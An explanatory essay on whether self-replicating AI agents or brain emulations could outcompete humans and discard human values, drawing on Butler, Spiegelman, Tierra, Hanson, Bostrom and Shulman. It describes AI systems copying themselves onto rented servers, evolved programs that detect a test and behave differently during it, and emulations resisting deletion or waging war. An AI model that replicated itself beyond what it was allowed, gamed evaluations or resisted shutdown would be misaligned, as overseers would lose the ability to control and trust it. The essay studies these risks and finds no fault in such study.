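# Could self-replicating digital agents outcompete humans and discard human values?

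## What the scenario claims and the ideas needed to judge it

Digital agents are computer programs that carry out tasks by choosing one action after another, with little human direction. Today's agents run on language models, which companies train on a vast amount of human writing. A more speculative kind is the emulation, a digital mind that engineers would make by scanning a particular person's brain and running a model of it. Both kinds are software, so a second copy costs little beyond the hardware that runs it. Philosophers, economists, biologists and AI researchers have asked what would happen if such agents could multiply freely and had to compete with each other and with people for energy, computing power and land.

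The agents would start with many human traits, such as curiosity, humour, affection, a liking for rest and perhaps consciousness, because they descend from human minds or human culture. Some of these traits would help an agent support itself. The others would use up time and computing power that a rival without them could put into making more copies. Over many rounds of copying, agents without those traits would make up a growing share of the population, and the result could be a rich and technically brilliant world that contains very little that people care about. Biological humans would be competing too, but they reproduce slowly and their bodies take a lot of resources to maintain.

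The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this scenario at length in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), but did not predict it. He saw no strong reason for or against treating it as the default outcome. He was arguing against the comfortable view that evolution, which produced creatures like us, will keep producing things worth having.

The outcome could happen even if nobody wants it. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, compares it with the spread of farming. Farming produced more food per acre than foraging, so farmers outnumbered foragers when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Farming spread even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced, and most people would probably have voted against the change.

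The competitive scenario differs from a better-known fear, in which a single very capable AI takes over the world in pursuit of a fixed wrong goal, such as turning all available matter into paperclips. In that case the harm comes from a mistake in one system's goal, and the remedy is to get that goal right. In the competitive scenario there may be millions of agents with all sorts of goals, each doing roughly what its owner asked, and the typical goal shifts because some agents leave more copies than others. A well-designed first generation would not be enough if its descendants changed or somebody else's agents crowded them out. The essay *Varieties of Doom* finds the same distinction in the writing of the blogger Scott Alexander, whose argument rests on markets that stop representing any human desire and does not require AI that defies its makers. The two outcomes also tend to exclude each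 other, because an AI that suppressed every rival would end the competition.

### Replicators, lineages and selection

A replicator is anything that causes further copies of itself to exist, whether it is a molecule, a program or an AI system. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who popularized the word, defined it more loosely as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). Under both definitions, a replicator can rely on other things to help copy it, as genes rely on the machinery of the cell and viruses on a host. An AI system that spreads because customers like it and pay for more of it is therefore a replicator, and so is one that copies its own files onto a rented server.

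A lineage is a line of copies and descendants that share inherited traits. Successive versions of one company's AI model might form one. Fitness is how many lasting copies a lineage leaves compared with its rivals. A fitter lineage is not necessarily better in any moral sense. As Bostrom points out, a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals. Selection is the process by which traits that help a lineage leave more copies become more common.

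The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory of natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those respects. Suppose each red program leaves two copies, each blue program leaves three, and the copies keep their colour. The share of blue programs will then grow with each generation. The same arithmetic applies to genes, customs and computer files, because it doesn't depend on how the trait passes from parent to copy.

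Lewontin's best illustration is an experiment on RNA molecules, which are not alive. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA with the raw materials and the enzyme needed to copy it, and occasional copying errors produced variants. When the mixture also contained a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant variant every 2.0. At those rates, if the two start in equal numbers, the variant outnumbers the ordinary RNA a hundred to one after about 26 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the variant had no advantage. A trait's fitness therefore depends on the environment, and a change of environment can erase its advantage.

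In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith adds some refinements that matter for software. Variation need not be random, so engineers can supply it through deliberate redesign. Selection can be done by a human breeder. Copies need not be exact, provided they resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. The speed of reproduction also matters. If two types both split in two, one every day and the other every two days, every individual has the same number of offspring, yet the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of only about 1.41 per day.

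### How a small cost compounds

Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and one puts everything it has into copying itself while the other spends a quarter of an hour a day, about 1% of its time, on music. The second then leaves 99 lasting copies for every 100 the first leaves. After n generations it is 0.99ⁿ times the size of the first, which falls to one hundredth after about 458 generations (n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99). A lineage that spends 10% of its time on music reaches that fraction of its rival's size after about 44 generations.

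The same calculation works for shares of a population. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formula, in which a type's share in the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. The music lovers' share falls from 50% to 49.75% in the first generation and to just under 1% by the 458th.

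How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation and put its length at three months to a year. Agents that only copied themselves could have much shorter generations, and the last column below assumes one generation a day.

| Cost per generation | Generations to reach 1/100 of the rival | At one year each | At three months each | At one day each |
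|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 4,603 years | 1,151 years | 12.6 years |
| 1% | 458 | 458 years | 115 years | 15 months |
| 10% | 44 | 44 years | 11 years | 6 weeks |

With a head start, the music lovers would still be overtaken, only later. If they began a hundred times more numerous than their rival, the rival would match their numbers after the same 458 generations.

The phrase "1% of its growth" is ambiguous. It could mean 1% fewer copies per generation, as the calculation assumes, or a 1% lower exponential growth rate. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) shows that biologists who confuse the two misjudge the strength of selection. For lineages that double each generation, applying the 1% to the growth rate increases the result from 458 generations to about 664.

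The example makes much stronger assumptions than that. It assumes that the trait's disadvantage stays constant and that the trait never brings a compensating benefit. But a trait that is a disadvantage in ordinary times may save its owners in bad ones. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with desert plants, whose dormant seeds produce nothing in a good year but are all that is left after a drought. Over fifty generations, a 1% disadvantage per generation reduces a lineage to 61% of its rival's size. If one disaster in that time destroys two-fifths of the rival but spares the lineage with the trait, the two are roughly equal again. Lo and Zhao model this possibility with AI lineages that spend resources on helping people and get human help after a failure.

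The sum also assumes that agents who share a value do nothing to protect one another. They might trade on better terms among themselves or tax the lineages that spend nothing on that value, and a subsidy of about 1% would cancel a cost of 1%. Chevin describes cases in which a type's advantage depends on how common it is, and others in which a faster-growing type loses its advantage as the population nears the limit of its resources, because it was only better at filling empty space. The sum therefore holds in a crowded world only if spending on music is still a disadvantage there.

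Finally, the calculation sets no end to the competition. If some agreement or authority ended it after fifty generations, the lineage with the 1% disadvantage would have lost about two-fifths of its size relative to its rival. The lineage with the 10% disadvantage would be down to half a percent of its rival's size. Whether anything is left to save therefore depends heavily on how large the disadvantage is and when the competition stops, and neither is known.

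### The argument in five links

The scenario needs all of the following to hold.

1. Digital agents can copy themselves.
2. The copies vary, and they inherit their differences.
3. The resources they need are limited.
4. Traits that humans value are costly to keep.
5. Nothing stops the competition.

People already copy AI systems routinely. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Autonomous replication is harder because an AI system would have to obtain computing resources and run copies of itself on them without human help. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take the view that the self-copying researchers have seen so far did not arise through evolution but could make it possible. Their critic, Boudry, agrees that uncontrolled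 evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how near it is.

Copying alone is also not enough for evolution. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze (2026) points out that a language model that duplicates its own file exactly will replicate but never evolve. Hintze built tiny language models that passed on a text with occasional errors. One error turned "ever" into "evs." in a comment that the program never executes, and all twenty of that mutant's offspring carried it. Perfect copying would remove this source of change, but not the differences that already exist between one company's agents and another's. Evolving AI could also inherit what its predecessors had learned and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute.

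Scarcity is a link in the argument because it determines what happens to the losers. Selection can occur without it. Lewontin notes that two strains of bacteria with different division times will change in proportion even in unlimited broth. With room for everyone, the music lovers could keep growing in number forever while their share of the population shrank toward zero. In a world with room for a million agents, they would fall from 500,000 to about 9,900 in 458 generations, and to a single agent in roughly 1,375 generations. Bostrom distinguishes these two senses of being outcompeted and counts both as disasters, the milder one because the winners would take resources that could have gone to better lives. He also doubts that abundance could last, since even expansion into space at the speed of light adds resources more slowly than unchecked copying adds agents. The end point would be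 a Malthusian state, in which the population has grown until the average member earns only enough to keep itself going.

The claim that valued traits put agents at a competitive disadvantage is the most contested of the five. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, objects that harsh competition produced human beings, including their values, so a model in which competition only strips values away must be wrong somewhere. This is a good objection to the idea that competition always destroys values, but it is less reassuring about software. Affection and play helped animals that had to raise children and live in groups, and agents that copy themselves in a second do neither. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a different reason for reassurance. It argues that people select AI for being useful to them, which breeds submissiveness and flattery,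 whereas a drive to dominate comes from a long struggle over resources. That argument holds only as long as people do the selecting. Traits can also disappear without being a disadvantage. In Hintze's experiments, the parts of the inherited text that affected reproduction adapted and the rest drifted, so a value that neither helps nor hinders reproduction could still decay through accumulated copying errors.

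The last link is more political than biological. In Assadi's analysis, a world government, firm agreements among states or very strong defences could each interrupt the process without having to abolish competition. People can still choose their future when firms compete for customers under laws a legislature can change, but states that must adopt whatever their rivals adopt or be defeated are in the same position as the foragers.

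## Early theories and experiments on artificial replicators, 1863 to 1998

### Butler's conjecture

The idea that machines might breed, evolve and displace people is almost as old as the theory of natural selection. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were building their own successors. In his account, usefulness to people played the same role in the development of machines that natural selection plays in the evolution of living things.

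Butler expected machines to end up ruling the world, and to rule kindly. People would be to machines roughly what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than in their present "wild state". He expected kindness because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build the next generation. If humanity died out, the machines would suffer as badly as people would if they lost all their animals.

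Butler thought machines would depend on people only until they developed "reproductive organs" of their own. He believed this was a very long way off, but pointed out that machines already helped to make machines and that people had every interest in making them better at it. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

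Even while the condition holds, the conjecture is weaker than it looks, because machines that depend on people have a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to give them good lives. Butler's comparison included sheep and cattle, and he had to argue that being raised for meat had made these animals happier on the whole. Lo and Zhao have since put a version of the conjecture into equations.

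Butler was gloomier in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he argued that market demand would supply the missing organs, because people put enormous effort into making machines "breed better and better". He also saw that no single machine has to copy itself whole. Just as bees help clover to reproduce, a society of machines could reproduce by having different machines make different parts.

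Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, told a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867 that machines that made slightly varied copies of themselves would undergo natural selection. He thought this selection might give them powers of cooperation, sympathy and moral character. In 1879, by contrast, the novelist George Eliot had a narrator imagine a planet full of machines that carried on something as intricate as human language without consciousness, because it had turned out to be a burden.

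### What replicators kept and lost in experiments

Nobody could test such guesses until the 1960s, when Spiegelman's group began to copy RNA in test tubes. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to RNA molecules if they were selected only for how fast they multiplied. They used the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature this RNA carries instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. The group supplied the enzyme, so a molecule needed only the parts that let the enzyme recognise and copy it.

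The researchers let the RNA copy itself for 20 minutes, then moved a small sample into a fresh mixture. They did this 74 times, cutting the copying time in stages to 5 minutes, so molecules that finished early had the best chance of getting into the next sample.

After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its genome. *Viruses and Evolution* gives the original length as 4,217 units and the final length as 218, but the second figure is much too short to fit the 1967 measurements. According to a later review, *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the site that the enzyme recognises.

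The new molecules also multiplied about 15 times as fast as the originals. By weight, the mixture produced RNA 2.6 times as fast, and each molecule was 17% of the original size (2.6 / 0.17 ≈ 15). Their shorter length accounts for a factor of about six. Mills and colleagues attributed the rest to a better fit between the RNA and the enzyme.

The virus needed the lost genes to infect bacteria, but in a test tube with the enzyme supplied, they only slowed copying. Affection and play could likewise slow a digital agent's replication. But the experimenters had selected for speed, and other conditions favoured other molecules, as with Spiegelman's resistant variant. When Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) made one of RNA's four building blocks scarce, a variant from the earlier work copied itself at only a quarter of its normal rate. They started again from the viral RNA under the same shortage, and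 after ten transfers another variant had taken over.

The biologist Thomas Ray ran a similar experiment with computer programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Programs took turns on the processor, and when the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting them, usually starting with the oldest and the most error-prone. Random changes to the code introduced variation.

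As with the RNA, shorter versions soon appeared. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine. Parasites, which Ray had not planned, appeared next. The ancestor measured its own length by searching for a marker at each end, and one wrong bit could turn a marker in the middle into a second end marker. A program with this error measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other but let them run each other's code.

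Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that evaded this resistance. Other programs hijacked the parasites' processor time to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. In communities dominated by these hijackers, some programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats invaded the groups. So competition in Tierra shortened programs and also created new relationships between them, including a kind of cooperation that remained vulnerable to cheats.

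Ray could change the rule for allotting processor time, which determined whether short programs had an advantage. If every program got the same amount of time per turn, short ones did better. If time was proportional to length, size made no difference, and if long programs got more than their proportional share, selection favoured them.

*Computational Life* (2024) found that self-copying programs can arise from random code without any goal. Some of the same researchers added a test of a useful skill in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026). Their simulated world began with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each and no hand-written ancestor. Each program had to calculate the value of a formula for three different inputs. Passing raised its chance of interacting with another program from 30% to as much as 100%.

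In an interaction, the computer joined two programs end to end and ran the result. Copying happened only if the code itself wrote one program over the other. A correct answer therefore gave a program more chances to reproduce, but a program that could copy itself would soon overwrite a good solver that couldn't.

The first successful replicators used nearly all of their 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved problems fell. Up to that point, the result resembled Spiegelman's. Then a more compact kind took over, which copied itself with a few bytes and had room left for arithmetic, and the number of solved problems rose. When the researchers removed the reward, the compact replicators still took over because they survived random damage better, but they took longer. When the researchers removed the instruction that made compact copying easy, programs evolved a longer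 copying loop. This loop reliably took over with the reward, but without it the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

Problem-solving used memory and running time, but it survived because the environment rewarded it. This is limited reassurance for anyone who fears that replicators must lose everything except copying, since the researchers chose the test and ran it in every round, and no one would have done the same for music or affection. When the researchers penalised long running times, programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they evolved to detect the test by checking a value that was almost always zero outside it and seldom zero during it, and they stopped early only during the test. When the researchers took over the copying, programs solved more of the hard problems because they could devote all their memory to the task.

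### Farmer and Belin's warning

All of these replicators were contained. Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer, partly for safety. Self-copying programs that evolved in the code of real machines could become viruses that kept changing and so were hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs could not run outside the simulation, so they did not pose this risk.

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin doubted that the containers would always be enough. In *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1991), they predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms that could reproduce and evolve beyond their original design. These organisms would evolve much faster than living things do because they could inherit what their predecessors had learned or designed. Farmer and Belin thought the effect on humanity could be larger than that of the industrial revolution or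 nuclear weapons, and that the result could be a disaster or a beautiful creation. They wanted people to start shaping the outcome immediately.

Farmer and Belin's evidence was the computer virus, which copies itself, uses its host's energy and responds to its surroundings. In 1988, one halted computing at many major American universities and national laboratories. Viruses did not evolve on their own, however, because a random change to the code almost always broke it. New kinds appeared only when programmers wrote them. Farmer and Belin expected that someone would eventually write a virus that could tolerate such changes, and that it would develop far beyond its original form. The forecast is weakest on timing, for which they had little evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because it needs only one careless or malicious programmer.

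### Cheap copying and the Malthusian wage

In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who became an economist, asked what would happen to digital minds that obeyed the law, paid their debts and held jobs. He supposed that engineers would learn to copy human brains into computers before they learned to write human-level AI. He called these copies "uploads", and later writers call them emulations.

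His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers the copy's running costs and a minimum standard of living. The copy could also take out a loan for its hardware and repay it from its earnings. It needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once.

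As long as lawyers earn more than the lowest wage an upload lawyer will accept, it is worth making another copy of her. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, until it reaches her minimum. Most uploads might refuse to take part, but a few willing lawyers are enough to drive the wage down, provided they are too numerous to conspire to keep it up. The wage then falls to about the lowest that any capable upload lawyer will accept. Many of the old lawyers lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than ever, and a large share of those at work are copies of one person.

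The same thing happens in trades that no upload has yet learned, because an investor can lend one upload the cost of training and then copy the result. Hanson later gave Gizmodo, for *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, a formula for where the wage ends up:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra pay needed to get two good workers to compete for the job

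If training a digital lawyer costs $200,000 and the cost is spread across a million copies, each copy must earn only 20 cents to cover it. The wage then depends mainly on the price of computing, which may be far below the cost of meeting a human's physical needs.

The uploads in Hanson's scenario end up close to a Malthusian state. Thomas Malthus predicted the same for humanity in 1798, but the prediction has failed for biological humans for centuries, as Econlib notes in a discussion of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book on the scenario. Hanson attributes this to economies lately growing faster than populations. He thought a minority who valued very large families might eventually dominate the population, but only over many generations. Uploads would not need that long, because their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build computers and lenders can finance them.

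As wages approach the minimum, selection starts to act on values, because only uploads willing to live on very little keep making copies. Lenders speed up this selection by looking for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", who are the most likely to repay. Hanson expected the population to descend largely from a few such people and to have a relaxed attitude to death. A copy that ran out of money would regard its deletion as little worse than forgetting a drunken party. Few would raise children, who cost more than adult copies and take longer to earn anything.

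He expected uploads to keep some pleasures. Those who copied themselves recklessly would go broke, and leisure that made a worker more productive over the long run would pay for itself. Spending on "frills" that brought no such return would disappear. The music lovers faced the same kind of small disadvantage, but here bankers would do part of the selecting.

Hanson thought the change could nonetheless leave almost everyone better off. Wages would fall for humans too, but total wealth would rise, and people who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still grow richer. Uploads that were copied many times would be poor because they preferred many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. This is a serious argument for people with capital, but people who live on their wages would need to acquire some first or depend on taxes on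 uploads and their copies. Hanson preferred such taxes to a ban, though he admitted that governments have often failed to strike bargains of this kind. He added that a ban by one country would only delay the change until another country allowed it.

Engineers have since built capable AI without first learning to copy brains, which is not the order Hanson assumed. The wage argument still holds, because it requires only that workers be cheap to copy. The argument about values changes more, because an AI system's owner decides whether to run another copy. The system's own willingness to live cheaply therefore matters less than what the owner can earn from running it.

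Human wages also need not fall at first. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers first do the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, making human workers more productive and raising their pay. Once computers can do most jobs, replacement can outweigh this benefit, and wages can then fall as fast as the price of computers.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* restates the case for AI with a standard formula for an economy's output:

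Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ

L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output Y, which is a·Y/L. Suppose a is two-thirds and AI multiplies the labour force by a thousand while everything else stays fixed. The wage falls to a tenth of its earlier level. If capital also grows a thousandfold and the exponents add up to exactly 1, the wage doesn't change. If they add up to 0.9, perhaps because land can't increase along with everything else, the wage halves. Better technology, meaning a larger A, would push it back up.

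The result therefore depends on whether something stays scarce and on how fast technology improves. Epoch AI considers the argument plausible but not conclusive. It also notes that people could survive without wages by living on dividends, welfare or charity.

### The race for unclaimed stars

Hanson's second model applies to minds that face a shortage of resources and might look for more elsewhere, although he built it to work out what an alien civilisation spreading through space would look like from Earth. In Hanson (1998), *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, colonists send out small craft called seeds. Many seeds fail on the way, but one that reaches an "oasis", such as a star, uses what it finds there to grow and then sends out seeds of its own.

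The most important assumption is that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled oases, so each one belongs to whoever lands first. Hanson thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that colonists differ in their values or can change them, that colonies act independently, that technology has stopped improving, and that the expansion has lasted long enough for selection to take effect.

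A colony's number of successors is then

G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is the wealth it has built up for launching, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive. Waiting longer increases R. Flying farther or faster increases the losses, and faster seeds may also cost more.

Suppose a colony has the resources to launch a thousand seeds and one in five hundred survives, so that it founds two new colonies. A rival that launches only five hundred seeds can launch earlier, founding just one colony but founding it sooner. Over many generations, the rival's line gets ahead and takes the empty stars before the more fertile line arrives. Any colony at the frontier with surplus successors can therefore be overtaken by one that gives up the surplus for speed. This process stops when G, the average number of successors each colony leaves, has fallen to 1, however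 many seeds each colony launches. The frontier is then in a Malthusian state even though there is unlimited empty space ahead.

Small differences matter here for the same reason as in the music lovers example. When the leaders have covered 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy, a lineage that is 1% slower is 1,000 light-years behind. Using a simpler version of the model, Hanson concluded in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that frontier colonists would spend little on luxuries and ignore what happened to an oasis after their seeds had left.

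Most colonists eventually fall behind the frontier. Hanson thought that most of these would inherit their ancestors' preferences and hurry after it instead of settling down to build something lasting. He compared the expansion to a fire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A region it had passed through could look quiet and almost empty, with a few unused systems like our own. He proposed this as a way to reconcile such an expansion with the absence of visible aliens.

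Secure property rights would change the outcome, because colonists who were sure of their claim to a star could travel slowly, arrive late and spend their surplus on whatever they liked. The model also leaves out later, slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who could use what the first wave had ignored. Hanson listed this as perhaps its most serious omission. The researcher Carl Shulman later objected that patient colonists could keep their values while losing little speed.

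Hanson gave the assumptions of the simpler version at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants. He also allowed that frontier colonists could find value and happiness in hard lives, as people at subsistence level have done for most of history. He thought a strong and stable central government could prevent the race, but it would have to act early. While the home system is still growing and inventing, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who leaves without permission. Once its growth slows and enough varied colonists are far enough away, neither threats nor rewards from home can reach the frontier in time to affect it.

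## Digital minds in unrestrained competition, 2004 to 2016

The uploads in Hanson's 1994 essay work long hours for low pay, but each is still recognisably a person. Bostrom suspected that competition might go further, until nobody was left to enjoy what the economy produced. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* started an argument about how human a worker needs to be to be productive.

### Outsourced minds and endless work

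Bostrom began *The Future of Human Evolution* by arguing that life's progress from microbes to thinking creatures is poor evidence that the future will go well. Even if life died out before intelligence evolved on 99.9% of the planets where it appeared, thinkers on the other planets would still look back on a record of unbroken progress. We would see the same record whether such progress was common or rare. And even if the rise of intelligence was almost inevitable, a decline could follow.

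In his first scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", engineers learn to isolate parts of an emulation's mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An emulation then doesn't need to know arithmetic, because it can buy time on an arithmetic module when it does its accounts. It also hires a language module, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and runs its life. An emulation that prefers to do its own thinking, like a person who knits their own cardigans, is less efficient than its rivals and gradually loses to them.

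In this scenario, conscious minds disappear without anyone deciding to abolish them, because each step towards a network of specialised services saves money. Bostrom compared such networks to corporations and states. Most people assume these have no experiences of their own, and value them only for what they do for human beings. A civilisation could consist entirely of such structures and be richer and cleverer than ours, with no one in it whose welfare mattered. Bostrom did not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines were conscious and their lives went well.

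The scenario depends on mental abilities being worth more as separate modules than combined in one mind. Bostrom admitted that they might not be, since an arithmetic module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside. He also pointed to the economics of the firm, which studies when a company does better to buy a service than to provide it itself. Companies keep many tasks in-house because dealing with outsiders has its own costs. Digital minds might likewise keep many abilities together, but the efficient combination need not resemble a human mind. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or exchange them with other brains.

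In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but have few experiences worth having. People enjoy jokes, games, music and friendship because enjoying them helped their ancestors. In a digital economy, the fittest agent might do nothing but repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Humans escape this pressure for now because, Bostrom says, our desires are not adapted to our current surroundings. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men want to. Selection could eventually change this through genes or culture. He gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and whose women have nine children on average.

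Emulations could multiply far faster. If a population of a million doubled every day, it would reach a billion after ten days, and a government that had promised each emulation a minimum income would go bankrupt.

### Why art and play might stop paying

Humans and other animals have always done things that look useless, which is a reason to doubt that competition eliminates such behavior. Biologists explain many of these as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthy mates. Art and wit might likewise survive among digital minds as proof of ability.

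Bostrom had three doubts about this. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, and emulations don't need mates to reproduce. Second, emulations could prove their qualities using fewer resources. A bank considering a loan already looks at the applicant's account statements instead of their watch, and an auditor could inspect a digital mind directly. Third, some costly signals have no value in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth to show how much they had.

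Easy inspection is the most serious of these problems, because it would remove the need for display even among agents that still compete for partners and status. But an auditor can certify only what it knows how to measure, and it may have to test a mind's originality by asking it to create something original. That would preserve some creative work, though perhaps only as an entrance test.

### The singleton remedy

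Bostrom called agents that remain conscious and spend part of their resources on what makes life good "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals spend everything on fitness. Bostrom saw only two ways to save the eudaemonic agents if their rivals leave more copies of themselves. One is to stop the rivals from arising, and the other is to change the rules so that agents that live well are also fit.

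He thought the first would fail. Engineers could check every copy against the original to eliminate random errors, but minds also change as they learn, gain new abilities and influence each other. To prevent all of this change, a society would have to ban experiment and growth. Even that would come too late, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure if they could.

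The second option resembles ordinary economic policy. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, conscious minds, so that firms would outsource only where the gain was largest. It need not eliminate every mindless agent, and robots without feelings could even make eudaemonic agents better off by increasing total wealth.

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that a free market would preserve conscious minds on its own, even though people who value them can pay to keep them in existence. First, the more productive agents might take the others' property by force or by influencing governments. Second, eudaemonic agents or their descendants might change their preferences, and nothing ensures that as many would change back. Third, the survival of good lives in the distant future is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that their own contribution will make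 almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

A single country could correct these failures at home but would still face the same competitive pressure from other countries. Suppose two equally large digital economies compete, one doubling every month and the other taking 10% longer because it subsidises leisure. The first is about twice as large as the second after one year and more than forty times as large after five. A country that foresaw this might drop its subsidies long before it fell behind. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to punish it for being generous.

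A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of great powers or a shared moral code that enforced itself. It could leave most of life alone and step in only when something threatened its basic rules. Bostrom acknowledged that it might also become a permanent worldwide tyranny, a danger other writers have emphasized.

He also considered what would happen without a singleton. In a war over resources, eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers would probably form mixed alliances rather than fight on opposite sides. If digital minds could prove their loyalty by letting others inspect them, an alliance might become permanent, and the eudaemonic members of the winning side would then be safe. But the winning alliance would itself be a singleton, created with more bloodshed.

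All of this reasoning applies only if competition favours agents without good lives. Bostrom took no position on whether it does, or on whether anyone should be working towards a singleton now.

### Clans that sacrifice their members

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competitors he called "superorganisms" could worsen competitive pressure or end it. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to further the group's aims. Ants and bees behave somewhat like this because they are close relatives. Copies of one emulation are even closer, since they begin with the same memories and values.

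Such a clan could save one of its members when she was most alert, then run a fresh copy from that moment for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks under an hour. The clan could also test different training methods, or changes to the emulation software, on thousands of copies. It would keep the best copies and delete the rest, so its advantage would grow with each round. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape either procedure.

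Only a few people need to be willing to do this, because they can fill the world with copies of themselves. Shulman cited a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. Others might accept deletion as soldiers accept the risk of death, knowing that other copies would carry on their projects. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let a clan outbid ordinary emulations for the computers those emulations need to stay alive.

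Deterrence might also fail. Suppose either of two countries can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would not strike, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism might consider the attack worthwhile, because it could restore its dead from saved copies once it had built new hardware, partly from captured resources.

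The same loyalty could also help end the competition. A government could staff its police and army with thoroughly tested copies, and replace each copy after a short time so its values did not drift. Two governments that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side. The teams could examine everything in both countries, communicate only in short public messages, and then be reset to their saved state so they took no secrets home. With enough such treaties, rival clans could form a singleton. Shulman thought this made a bad singleton more likely and endless competition less likely, and recommended choosing the first emulations for their benevolence. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) extended the argument to any intelligent software that could replace human workers.

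Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He observed that the parts of a body or members of a small team share values much more closely than members of a species or a nation do, which suggests that sharing values widely is difficult. Copies that do different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. A clan that repeatedly restarts from one saved mind loses much of that learning.

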